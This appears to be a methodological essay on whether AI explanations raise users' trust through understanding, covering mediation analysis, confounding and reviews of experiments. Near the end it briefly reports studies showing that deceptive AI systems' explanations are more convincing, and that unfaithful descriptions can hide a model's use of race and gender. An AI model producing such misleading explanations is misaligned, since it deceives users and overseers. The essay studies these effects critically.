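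| Arrow in Rehman's model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explainability → understanding | .349 |
| Visibility of the system's workings → understanding | .297 |
| Understanding → trust | .388 |
| Perceived accuracy → trust | .492 |
| Trust → belief that one's trust is well judged | .631 |
| Belief that one's trust is well judged → reliance | .600 |

All of these are self-ratings, so "understanding" means perceived understanding and "reliance" means what people say they do. The model follows the chain that explainable-AI researchers usually assume, and every coefficient in the table is positive and statistically significant. Multiplying the coefficients from explainability to reliance gives .349 × .388 × .631 × .600 = .051. So even if every link were causal, a large improvement in how explainable a system seems would have little effect through this chain on how much people say they rely on it.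 Perceived accuracy was also more strongly associated with trust than understanding was, which fits the pooled figures for performance and explainability.

The correlation between understanding and trust in this survey was .582. The coefficient of .388 is smaller because it leaves out what understanding shares with perceived accuracy. The difference matters for meta-analyses because some studies report only a coefficient. For those studies, Zhang and colleagues estimated the correlation by multiplying a positive coefficient by .98 and adding .05. Applied to .388, that formula gives .43, well below the actual correlation.

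Rehman's results fit the assumption that explanations raise trust by improving understanding, but Rehman says they "do not establish causal mediation" because everyone answered at a single point in time. Besides some people's tendency to rate everything highly, there are several other reasons why understanding and trust could be positively correlated.

### Trust may come first

Rehman mentions that users who trust a system may feel that they understand it as a result. Suppose a loan officer has used a model for a year and it has rarely failed. She trusts it and finds it familiar, so she agrees on a questionnaire that she understands how it works. She would have given the same answer if she had never looked at a chart explaining it. Rehman adds that relying on a system may shape trust instead of resulting from it.

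The survey data can't rule out that trust increases understanding, rather than the other way round. Rehman's coefficient of .388 for understanding as a predictor of trust can be calculated from three published correlations: understanding with trust (.582), perceived accuracy with trust (.645) and understanding with perceived accuracy (.393). If the same correlations are used to predict understanding from trust and perceived accuracy, the coefficient for trust is about .56. It is larger only because perceived accuracy correlates more strongly with trust than with understanding, so the difference isn't evidence that trust increases understanding. With perceived accuracy held constant, the correlation between understanding and trust is .47, whichever causes the other.

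A model can also fit the correlations well even if it has the causal direction wrong. In the simplest version of the chain, explainability affects understanding and understanding affects trust. The correlation between explainability and trust should then equal the product of the other two correlations. A chain that runs backwards, from trust to understanding to explainability, implies the same product, so correlations between these three ratings can't distinguish the two chains. In Rehman's data the product is .518 × .582, or .30, but the actual correlation is .527, so neither simple chain is enough to explain it. Rehman's full model comes closer because it includes perceived accuracy.

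Quiz scores are less open to this problem than self-ratings, because people can't learn which feature mattered most just by trusting the model. But trust could still affect how much they learn, which could produce a correlation in either direction. Officers who think the model is worth using may study its charts carefully and score higher, while those who trust it so completely that they never look at the charts may score lower.

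### Something else may raise both

Education, skill with numbers and a general trust in technology are also possible confounders because, like statistical training, they could raise both comprehension and trust. People who like new technology tend to read about it, so they may already know how such models work.

In Rehman's survey, people who said they knew more about AI in general also reported more understanding of their chosen system (a correlation of .377) and more trust in it (.467). If knowledge of AI were the only thing connecting understanding with trust, the correlation between them would be about .18 (.377 × .467). The actual correlation was .582, so this measure of knowledge leaves most of it unexplained.

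Differences between the systems people chose may explain more of the correlation. One person might have chosen a navigation app that says it is changing the route because of an accident and is usually right. Another might have chosen a video service whose suggestions are hard to understand and mostly unwelcome. The first person would report more understanding and more trust because the app is easier to understand and more useful. Rehman didn't record which type of system each person chose, so nobody can compare people who rated the same type.

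### Attention can affect both scores

Some online volunteers don't read carefully. Suppose researchers give people a 21-question comprehension quiz and ask them to rate their trust in a good model from 1 to 7. One participant in ten clicks at random, and these people average 8 correct answers and a trust rating of 4, the middle of the scale. The rest pay attention and average 16 correct answers and a rating of 5.2. Within each group, comprehension and trust are unrelated, with standard deviations of 3 for the quiz and 1.2 for trust.

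The correlation across all participants is .18, close to the pooled average for explainability, and it comes entirely from mixing the two groups. If the model were bad and the attentive people rated it 2.8 on average, the correlation would be −.18. Careless answers can therefore make understanding seem to raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones. The same pattern would appear if explanations helped people judge which models to trust. Screening out careless participants helps, but attention also varies among the rest, and a tired person may do slightly worse on the quiz and give a slightly more neutral rating.

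### Why control variables are not enough

Researchers usually respond to these problems by measuring the suspected confounders and adjusting for them statistically. In effect, they compare people with the same level of education or the same score on a numeracy test. This removes only the confounding that these measures capture, and any other confounding remains in the correlation.

Suppose that numeracy correlates at .50 with both comprehension and trust, and that nothing else connects the two. Comprehension and trust will then correlate at .50 × .50, or .25. Adjusting for a perfect measure of numeracy would reduce that correlation to zero. But a real study might include only a few numeracy questions, and perhaps 60% of the variation in the scores reflects numeracy while the rest is noise. Adjusting for those scores would leave a spurious correlation of .12, nearly half the original, even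 if the study measured comprehension and trust perfectly.

Larger samples make this worse. With 342 people, the leftover .12 would be statistically significant a little more than half of the time. With 2,000, it would be significant almost every time. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) used simulations and mathematical analysis and found that false positives were most common, with rates approaching 100% in some cases, when samples were large and measures were moderately reliable.

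Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring confounders better. Some earlier work had suggested that adjusting for a more reliable measure could sometimes remove less of the bias, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) finds that this pattern was an artefact. Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend statistical methods that account for a measure's unreliability, but these too only work for confounders that somebody has measured.

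Rehman's model has an arrow from knowledge of AI to understanding but none from knowledge of AI to trust, so the .388 coefficient isn't adjusted for knowledge of AI. Adding that arrow, using the published correlations, lowers the coefficient only to about .37. This is some evidence against the idea that people who know more about AI simply score higher on everything. But the measure of AI knowledge consists of three self-ratings, one of them about confidence in using AI tools. Rehman didn't ask about education, and none of the ratings covers numeracy or trust in technology generally. If one of these raises both understanding and trust, the .37 still includes its effect, except for the part that overlaps with perceived accuracy and self-rated knowledge of AI.

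## What it takes to show that comprehension is the cause

Unlike statistical adjustment, randomisation also deals with confounders that nobody has measured. Suppose a bank tosses a coin to decide whether each loan officer sees a chart beside the model's recommendation. Officers with and without the chart will then differ only by chance in numeracy, education and fondness for technology. If those with the chart trust the model more, by more than chance can explain, the chart caused the difference. The same is true if they score higher on a comprehension quiz.

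But the coin flip only randomised which officers saw the chart. Among those who saw it, the officers who understood it best may still be the most numerate or attentive, as in a survey. The chart may also have raised comprehension by teaching officers how the model works, and separately raised trust by making the bank look open.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let T(e, c) be the trust an officer would report, where e is 1 if she sees the chart and 0 if she doesn't, and c is how well she comprehends the model. Let C(1) be the comprehension she would have with the chart, and C(0) without it. Suppose she would get 14 of 21 quiz questions right with the chart and 8 without, and would rate her trust at 4.6 out of 7 with the chart and 4.0 without. Then C(1) is 14, C(0) is 8, T(1, 14) is 4.6 and T(0, 8) is 4.0.

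How much of the difference comes from comprehension depends on T(1, 8), the trust she would report if she saw the chart but understood no more than she would have without it. Suppose T(1, 8) is 4.2.

| Effect of the chart on trust | Definition | This officer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | T(1, C(1)) − T(0, C(0)) | 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6 |
| Indirect (through comprehension) | T(1, C(1)) − T(1, C(0)) | 4.6 − 4.2 = 0.4 |
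| Direct (by any other route) | T(1, C(0)) − T(0, C(0)) | 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2 |

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) gives these definitions, and *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) still divides an effect in the same way. One could also calculate the indirect effect for an officer without the chart, as T(0, C(1)) − T(0, C(0)). The two versions differ if understanding the model affects her trust more when she has the chart.

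Nobody can observe T(1, 8), because once the officer sees the chart, she has whatever comprehension it gives her. We can estimate the total effect by comparing officers who see the chart with officers who don't, but neither group shows what happens when someone sees the chart without learning from it. Imai and colleagues note that some statisticians are uncomfortable drawing conclusions about quantities that nobody could ever observe.

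A total effect of zero doesn't rule out an indirect effect through comprehension. A chart might add 0.4 to an officer's trust by making the bank look open, while the sex bias she discovers by understanding the chart takes 0.4 away. An experiment that only compared trust with and without the chart would show no effect, even though comprehension had lowered her trust.

An indirect effect of zero also does not show that comprehension has no influence on trust. If the chart is so badly designed that nobody learns from it, the indirect effect is zero however much comprehension matters. To find out whether comprehension affects trust, a researcher needs to compare T(1, 14) with T(1, 8), or trust at any other two levels of comprehension with the same explanation. This question is somewhat easier to answer than how much of a particular chart's effect on trust comes from changing comprehension.

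### Multiplying two coefficients

Most researchers who want to separate the two effects use a method that Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986. They randomise the explanation, measure comprehension and trust, and fit two equations:

C = constant + *a*E + error

T = constant + *c′*E + *b*C + error

E is 1 for people who saw the explanation and 0 for the rest. The coefficient *a* is how much the explanation raised comprehension. The coefficient *b* is how much more trust people report for each extra point of comprehension, among people who saw the same explanation. *a* × *b* estimates the indirect effect, *c′* estimates the direct effect, and the two add up to the total effect.

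Imai and colleagues proved that *a* × *b* equals the average indirect effect under certain assumptions. One is that who receives the explanation is unrelated to how people would have responded anyway, which the coin toss guarantees. Another is that a point of comprehension adds the same amount of trust with or without the explanation, though researchers can relax this assumption by adding a term to the equations.

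The difficult assumption is that comprehension and trust have no unmeasured common cause. Among people who saw the same explanation and have the same measured characteristics, comprehension has to be as good as randomly assigned. If numeracy is unmeasured, and numerate officers understand the chart better and trust models more, the estimates of *b* and the indirect effect will be too high.

Measuring a common cause doesn't always help. Suppose the chart makes officers spend longer on each application, and the extra time both improves their comprehension and makes them more confident in the model. Time spent is then a common cause that the chart has changed. The proof by Imai and colleagues covers adjustment only for characteristics people had before they saw the explanation, so even with a perfect record of the time, researchers would need a further assumption to get a valid estimate.

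This makes *b* much like a survey correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) write in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* that asking people about a possible mediator "breaks" the experimental design, because it adds data that nobody randomised.

### Charts with and without a written explanation

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, used this approach to study language-model explanations of charts. They recruited 128 people online and showed them charts and heatmaps for seven models, which predicted things like credit risk, demand for rental bikes and faults in circuit boards. Everyone went through the seven scenarios twice, once with only the picture and once with an added text explanation generated by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half started with the versions that included the text.

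After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works" and with a statement that they trusted the model's prediction. In this experiment, E is the text rather than the chart, and C is perceived understanding rather than tested comprehension.

For each person, Truss and colleagues averaged the ratings across the seven scenarios and subtracted the average without the text from the average with it. They then fitted a line predicting the change in trust from the change in understanding. The slope of the line is *b*, and *c′* is the change in trust it predicts for someone whose understanding didn't change.

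| Quantity | Estimate on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Effect of the text on perceived understanding (*a*) | .351 |
| Extra trust per point of extra understanding (*b*) | .682 |
| Total effect of the text on trust | .255 |
| Indirect effect (*a* × *b*) | .239 (95% interval .115 to .380) |
| Direct effect (*c′*) | .016 (95% interval −.064 to .104) |

Taken at face value, the result means that 94% of the rise in trust came through understanding. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts by the older model GPT-4o, gave a similar result, with an indirect effect of .254 out of a total effect of .299. This agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't protect against confounding, because a confounder present in one sample would probably be present in the other.

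Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they measured understanding rather than manipulating it, and that the indirect effect therefore doesn't establish a causal mechanism by itself. They suggest that the texts may have helped people understand the charts, or that a logical-sounding text may have given them the illusion of understanding. In both readings, people trust the model more because they feel they understand it. A third possibility is that the feeling of understanding had no effect on trust.

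### The same numbers without any effect of understanding

Suppose that people who enjoyed reading a text gave higher marks to everything on the page. Let U be how much a person liked the texts, scaled so that the average is 0 and the variance is 1, and suppose that nobody measured it. Understanding and trust are then

C = *a*E + *g*U + noise

T = *d*E + *h*U + noise

where *g* and *h* are how strongly liking raises each rating on the pages with the text. C doesn't appear in the equation for T, so understanding has no effect on trust. When E goes from 0 to 1, a person's understanding changes by *a* + *g*U plus noise, and her trust changes by *d* + *h*U plus noise.

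A researcher who has no data on U will find that people whose understanding rose more also had a larger rise in trust. If *s*² is the variance of the noise in the change in understanding, the slope will be

*b* = *gh* ÷ (*g*² + *s*²)

which is above zero whenever liking raises both ratings. The regression gives C the credit for what U did. The estimated direct effect is whatever remains of the total, *d* − *ab*.

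Let *a* = .351, *d* = .255, *g* = .658, *h* = .580 and *s*² = .127. The slope is .382 ÷ .560, or .682. The estimated indirect effect is .351 × .682, or .239, which leaves .016 for the direct effect. These are exactly the results Truss and colleagues reported. Yet in this imaginary population the true indirect effect is zero, and teaching people more about the models would not change their trust.

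Subtracting each person's ratings without the text from their ratings with it removes some confounders. A person who gives high marks to everything will do so in both rounds, so the subtraction removes most of that habit's effect. It also removes the effects of numeracy and general trust in technology, as long as they add about the same amount to a rating with or without the text. Anything that varied between the two rounds can still confound the result. One person may have liked the texts, another may have grown bored in the second round and marked everything down, and a third may have guessed that the researchers hoped the texts would help.

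A direct effect close to zero can arise when both ratings mostly reflect one general impression of the page, so it is not strong evidence that understanding was the route. Suppose the text improves this impression by *m* points on average, each point adds *g* to the understanding rating and *h* to the trust rating, and there is little noise. Understanding then rises by *gm* and trust by *hm*. The two ratings rise in the same ratio for people whose impression improved more than average, so *b* is about *h* ÷ *g*. Multiplying *gm* by *h* ÷ *g* gives *hm*, which is the whole effect on trust, leaving no direct effect.

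As with Rehman's survey, the analysis also works in reverse, here with trust as the mediator and understanding as the outcome. Calculated from the spreads of the changes that Truss and colleagues published, the text's effect on understanding through trust is about .22, out of a total effect of .351. So most of the rise in understanding would seem to come from people trusting the models more.

### How much confounding it would take

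A confounder might have to be implausibly strong to explain a result completely. Imai and colleagues developed a sensitivity analysis that shows how strong it would have to be. The analysis uses ρ for the correlation between the errors in the equations for comprehension and trust. ρ is zero if comprehension and trust have no unmeasured common cause, and positive if something unmeasured raises both. The data contain no information about ρ, which could be anything between −1 and 1, but researchers can calculate the indirect effect for any value they assume.

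The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals the correlation between C and T after removing the effect of E. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the standard deviation was .748 for changes in understanding and .660 for changes in trust, so this correlation is about .682 × .748 ÷ .660, or .77. The formula gives the following results for these changes.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect of the text on trust |
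|---|---|
| 0 | .24 |
| .3 | .18 |
| .5 | .13 |
| .7 | .05 |
| .77 | 0 |

If one confounder explained an equal share of the variation in both changes, that share would have to be 77% to remove the effect entirely. Halving the effect would take a ρ of only a little over .5.

Imai and colleagues applied the method to a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley. They found that the indirect effect would disappear at a ρ of −.68, and called the finding relatively robust. In the experiment, 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. The second version made students more concerned about public order, and this concern seemed to make them less tolerant of the rally. But the two cases differ, because the most obvious confounder here was conservatism, which Imai and colleagues expected to increase both concern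 about order and, in some cases, sympathy for the Klan. Leaving it out would therefore hide the effect rather than create it.

In the experiment with the texts, the obvious confounders all raise both ratings, which makes the indirect effect look larger than it is. Participants also gave both ratings straight after the same scenario, on the same scale, with one statement for each. Two such ratings are more likely to overlap heavily than a quiz score and a trust questionnaire. The analysis therefore gives some reason to think the indirect effect isn't zero, but little reason to believe the figure of .239.

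### Using the random assignment as an instrument

Another way to estimate the effect of understanding works even if understanding and trust have a common cause. It relies only on chance differences in when people saw the text, which liking, boredom and numeracy can't have influenced. If the text raised understanding by .351 and trust by .255, and all of the increase in trust came from the increase in understanding, then each point of understanding must have added .255 ÷ .351, or .73, points of trust. Economists call a variable used this way an *instrument*.

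The weak point is the second "if". The text must affect trust only through understanding, so the direct effect has to be exactly zero. Mediation analysis is supposed to find out whether there is a direct effect, and the instrument method assumes the answer. Imai and colleagues make this objection to it. If the text has a direct effect, the estimate is too high by that amount divided by *a*:

| Assumed direct effect of the text on trust | Trust gained per point of understanding |
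|---|---|
| −.10 | 1.01 |
| 0 | .73 |
| .10 | .44 |
| .255 | 0 |

If the text directly changes trust by only a tenth of a scale point, the estimate changes by .28, because the method divides by the text's effect on understanding, which was small.

These texts could have affected trust directly, without improving comprehension. The researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to end each text with how the explanation helps real users, and to include any relevant accuracy improvements. Readers of the circuit board text were told that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which could reassure them without helping them understand the model any better. When Truss and colleagues left out the three scenarios whose texts contained performance figures, the remaining texts still raised trust by .224, so these figures explain little of the effect. That check doesn't rule out an effect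 of the confident tone or clear layout that all seven texts had.

The ratio of .73 is close to the slope of .682 from the mediation analysis because the estimated direct effect is close to zero. A general impression of the page would also produce a direct effect close to zero, so the two methods do not confirm each other.

The total effect on trust is also less certain than it looks. In the first round, before anyone had seen both versions, people with the text rated their understanding .349 higher than people without it, but their trust only .095 higher (95% interval −.126 to .315). The ratio of the trust difference to the understanding difference is therefore .27 in that round alone, rather than .73. Among the 75 people who passed every attention check, the ratio is .61.

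This may just reflect the imprecision of comparing two groups of 64. It could also mean that part of the effect on trust came from seeing one version after the other. The published averages imply that people who had read the texts first rated their trust at about 3.69 once the texts were gone, compared with 3.83 among people who hadn't seen any texts yet. If the first group had learned something from the texts that made them trust the models, one would expect their rating to be higher. A difference of this size could be due to chance, but it shows why Truss and colleagues say their evidence on trust rests on comparing each person's ratings of the two versions.

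An instrument also only provides information about people whose understanding it changes, and using one requires assuming that it lowers nobody's understanding. Ratings of understanding fell for 26% of participants when the text was present. Some of that will be random variation in how people fill in a scale, but the texts may have actually confused some people.

### Changing comprehension itself

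The obvious alternative is to randomise comprehension. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) explain why in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*. When the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no measures, an experiment that randomises only the treatment can never show even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative without assumptions that the experiment doesn't justify.

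A researcher could show every loan officer the same chart and train a random half of them until they get at least 18 of the 21 quiz questions right. This comes close to comparing T(1, 18) with T(1, 14), since the untrained officers still learn what they can from the chart. It assumes that the training changes trust only through comprehension. Half an hour of friendly instruction might make people think well of the bank or tired of it, so the other officers should get equally long and pleasant training on something unrelated to the model.

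The researcher also has to keep everyone in the analysis, including the officers who never reach 18. Those officers are likely to be less numerate and less attentive, so dropping them would make the trained group differ from the untrained group in more than training, which would reintroduce the confounders.

Even a successful experiment of this sort doesn't measure the chart's indirect effect on trust through comprehension. Researchers sometimes try to establish that effect with two experiments, one showing that the chart raises comprehension and another showing that comprehension raises trust. Imai and colleagues point out that this inference can fail if people respond differently. Suppose the chart raises comprehension by 6 points for half the officers, and each point lowers their trust by 0.1 because they notice what is wrong with the model. The other half find the chart confusing and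 lose 2 points of comprehension, each of which would have raised their trust by 0.3. On average, the chart raises comprehension by 2 points and each point raises trust by 0.1, so the two experiments would suggest that the chart increases trust through comprehension. In fact, that indirect effect lowers trust by 0.6 in both halves.

Through comprehension, the chart lowers trust by 0.6 in each half, even though both experiments have positive results on average. In the first half, the chart raises comprehension by 6 points, and each point lowers trust by 0.1. In the second half, it lowers comprehension by 2 points, and each point lost lowers trust by 0.3. Averaged over the two halves, the chart raises comprehension by 2 points and a point of comprehension raises trust by 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.2 rise in trust instead of the actual 0.6 fall.

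### Parallel, crossover and encouragement designs

Imai and colleagues suggest several designs that come closer. In a *parallel design*, the researcher randomly divides people between two simultaneous experiments. In the first, the researcher randomises only who sees the chart, which gives the total effect. In the second, the researcher randomises both who sees the chart and how well each person understands the model. Comparing people with and without the chart at the same assigned level of comprehension gives the direct effect. Subtracting this from the total effect gives the indirect effect, which runs through comprehension. For the officer above, the total effect would be 0.6, the direct effect 0.2 and the indirect effect 0.4.

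The subtraction relies on two assumptions. First, an officer who scores 14 because of training must trust the model exactly as much as she would if she had scored 14 without it. Without this assumption, Imai and colleagues say, the second experiment gives no information about the mechanism. Second, comprehension must have the same effect on her trust whether or not she has the chart. This must hold for each person, not just on average, and nobody can test that directly.

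Without the second of these assumptions, a parallel design can only narrow the indirect effect to a range. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on an experiment about whether news stories increase opposition to immigration by making people anxious. The true indirect effect in this population was .301 on a scale from −1 to 1. An experiment that randomised only the news story would place the effect between −.175 and .825, even with unlimited participants. A parallel design would place it between .090 and .693, which is still a wide range but shows that the effect is positive.

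In a *crossover design*, each person answers twice. The officer sees the chart, takes the quiz and rates her trust. The researcher then removes the chart, keeps her comprehension at the same level and asks her again, which gives T(0, 14). This suits comprehension better than most mediators, because people who learn something from a chart usually still know it a few minutes later. But trust lasts too, and an officer who has just rated hers at 4.6 may repeat that rating to be consistent. The design assumes that the first round has no such influence on the second.

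Researchers can't always set comprehension to a chosen level, and intensive training may itself affect trust. In an *encouragement design*, they only nudge comprehension up or down. They might offer a random group of officers a small payment for each correct answer on a later quiz, and give another group a distracting task. The nudge must affect trust only through comprehension, and it must not have the opposite of its intended effect on anyone. The second condition fails if, for example, the payment makes an officer so anxious that she learns less. In the immigration example, an encouragement design would put the indirect effect between .026 and .718, which is somewhat less precise than setting comprehension directly.

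The answer also applies mainly to people whose comprehension the payment can change. An officer who always reads charts closely will understand this one with or without the payment, and one who clicks through the pages at random won't understand it either way. The experiment can't show how comprehension would affect these officers' trust.

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, welcome psychologists' growing support for using experiments to study mediation, but warn that even experiments can't overcome some problems. They conclude that drawing inferences about mediators is far harder than earlier research suggests. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) also doubt that a single study, let alone a single statistical analysis, can often settle a question about a psychological process. These doubts are a reason to test whether comprehension affects trust with several experiments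 that change comprehension in different ways. Training, payments and simpler charts might each have side effects on trust, but those side effects are unlikely to be the same.

### Crossing comprehension with the quality of the model

Researchers can help address side effects within a single experiment by randomising two things: whether an officer gets training that improves her comprehension, and whether she works with a good model or a biased one. Here are some made-up results for average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

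| | Good model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| With training | 5.1 | 3.8 |

Training raises trust in the good model by 0.6 and lowers trust in the biased one by 0.6, so the effects would cancel out in an average over both models.

Suppose that 0.2 of the trust in each trained group is goodwill from a pleasant training session. The true effects of comprehension are then +0.4 for the good model and −0.8 for the biased one, which the researcher can't tell from either column alone. But the gap between the two effects is 1.2 with or without the goodwill, because the goodwill adds the same amount to both columns. The effects of flattering prose and an attractive chart would also cancel out, so neither could produce this gap unless it affected trust differently for the two models.

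The pattern isn't enough to show that comprehension is the cause unless researchers have randomised comprehension, because careless answers can produce the same pattern. Random assignment should put about as many careless people in the trained groups as in the untrained ones. Training might still make people pay closer attention to everything, including signs of bias unrelated to the chart, which is another reason to give the untrained groups a session of their own.

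The design also depends on officers recognising that a model is bad once they understand it. An officer who learns that the model takes 13 points off women's applications will trust it less only if she thinks the deduction is unfair or makes the model less accurate.

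## Ways an explanation can change trust without being understood

A loan officer might trust a model more just because it comes with a chart, or less because the chart looks strange to her. Either way, the chart changes her trust without teaching her anything about the model. The instrument method depends on the assumption that this never happens. Experiments suggest that it does, though some of the best-known ones are small.

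### Explanations with no information in them

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at a library photocopier that the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978. A researcher asked people at the machine if they could go first to copy five pages. Without a reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. Langer's team called such information *placebic*.

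Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a mock-up app that had no algorithm behind it. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and a third saw real ones, which mentioned things like calorie needs and how certain the system was.

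| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic text contained nothing to understand, yet it raised both trust and perceived understanding. A researcher relying on self-ratings could easily conclude, wrongly, that people trusted the app more because they understood it better.

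Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and didn't test the answers statistically. A gap as large as 2 against 9 would rarely arise by chance, but one as large as 0 against 4 would arise about 9% of the time. The placebic text also wasn't completely empty, because it included a promise that people would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

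Two larger experiments give the effect less support. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen had an assistant recommend chess moves to about 100 online workers. Some workers saw only the move, some also saw a placebic remark ("This move is the most advantageous"), and some also saw a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The three groups were about equally satisfied with the assistant. In a test without its help, average scores were .129 for the group that had seen useful remarks, .102 for the placebic group and .110 for the group that had seen only moves.

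The same team's *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. People were about equally satisfied with the assistant whether they got placebic or useful explanations (a difference of .04 standard deviations). In the test, useful explanations reduced the average error to 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 with placebic explanations and 2.87 with none. But people who got placebic explanations were no more satisfied with their practice session than people who got none.

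Neither experiment measured trust, so both are only indirect evidence against Eiband and colleagues' result. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites a 2021 experiment by Bingjie Liu, in which placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human, not a machine, had written them. If that holds generally, the photocopier result may be a poor guide to how people treat software.

Other recent studies found that trust rose with every kind of explanation they tested. In a loan-approval task, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports average trust of 2.98 without explanations and between 3.51 and 4.22 with them, depending on the type. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a rise for explanations given as rules, pictures or ordinary language. The researchers didn't compare these explanations with empty ones,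 so the rise could equally be due to the presence of an explanation or to its content.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) replaced the explanation of an energy forecast with one written for a different forecast. The mismatched explanation raised readers' confidence about as much as the original. However, the readers were two language models standing in for people, so the experiment would need to be repeated with human readers.

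### More explanation and more confidence in mistakes

Explanations with real content can also raise trust when they shouldn't. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, gave six radiologists 36 scans of small lung growths, along with a model's estimate of how likely each was to be cancer. Twelve scans came with only the estimate. Another 12 also came with the model's scores for features such as how round the growth was and how sharp its edges were. The last 12 came with the estimate, the scores and example images for each feature. The researchers chose the scans so that the model was wrong about half of them.

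When the model was right, the radiologists were fairly confident in it however much explanation they saw. When it was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with fuller explanations. The fullest explanation also made their own diagnoses more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Six radiologists are too few to show more than a tendency. The researchers also divided the scans among the three versions, so each version had only six wrong estimates, and the mistakes in one set may have been harder to spot. The radiologists had to judge flat images without the patient's history, which they would normally have. Gallée and colleagues think this may have made the radiologists more willing to defer to the model.

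*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* quotes the interpretation that people take an explanation as "a general signal of competence" and don't evaluate its content. This would explain the results for both the radiologists and the placebic app. But the radiologists' results don't show whether it is right, because the radiologists may have read the scores carefully, recognised the criteria they use themselves, and found the case for the wrong diagnosis convincing.

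### Explanations that look right

People may judge an explanation by whether it resembles the reasons they would give. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues showed 60 students 40 photos of cats and dogs, each labelled by a supposed classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. A third of the students saw only the labels. Another third also saw highlights on telling features, such as ears and snouts, and the rest saw highlights on uninformative areas, such as patches of fur or trees in the background.

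The students then predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new photos right. The type of explanation accounted for 29% of the variation in the gap between their predictions and its actual accuracy. Students who had seen the uninformative highlights expected more mistakes than the others. They also gave lower estimates when asked directly how accurate the classifier was, though explanation type accounted for only 13% of the variation in those estimates. Students who had seen ears and snouts highlighted didn't expect higher accuracy than those who had seen no explanation.

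Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, which is only part of trust. They also point out that an explanation can look meaningless and still be correct, because a classifier may identify a dog by the grass behind it. Someone who saw this would have good reason to expect mistakes on photos with different backgrounds, even if the classifier had done well so far.

An explanation can also look sensible and be wrong about the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 47 law students what a model should use to predict whether defendants on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, and showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three simplified descriptions of it.

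| What the students saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 9% |
| A description with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| A description with none of these | 70% |
| A description with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. All three descriptions gave the same prediction as the model at least 97% of the time. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement *fidelity*, and they prove that even perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee that a description names the features the model uses. Suppose *x*₁ is an acceptable feature, *x*₂ is an objectionable one, and the two are always equal. The model predicts "risky" whenever *x*₂ is at least 0. If a description replaces *x*₂ with *x*₁ in that rule, its predictions will always match the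 model's, even though it names the wrong feature. Real features are rarely identical, but race may be closely related to several others, such as where a person lives.

Language models can now produce plausible explanations for almost any answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found deceptive systems more convincing than honest ones when both gave explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on 125 people with a high-school education, using maths and science questions from entrance exams. The questions were too hard for most of them. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct.

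| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

People found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the reasoning text. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, without access to how the first model worked. As with the placebic app, people felt they had learned about a process that the argument couldn't have described.

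Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts make people accept both right and wrong answers, but the figures for wrong answers offer little support for this. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the rise from 54% to 58% could easily be chance, and the full reasoning text produced no rise.

### Explanations that clash with expectations

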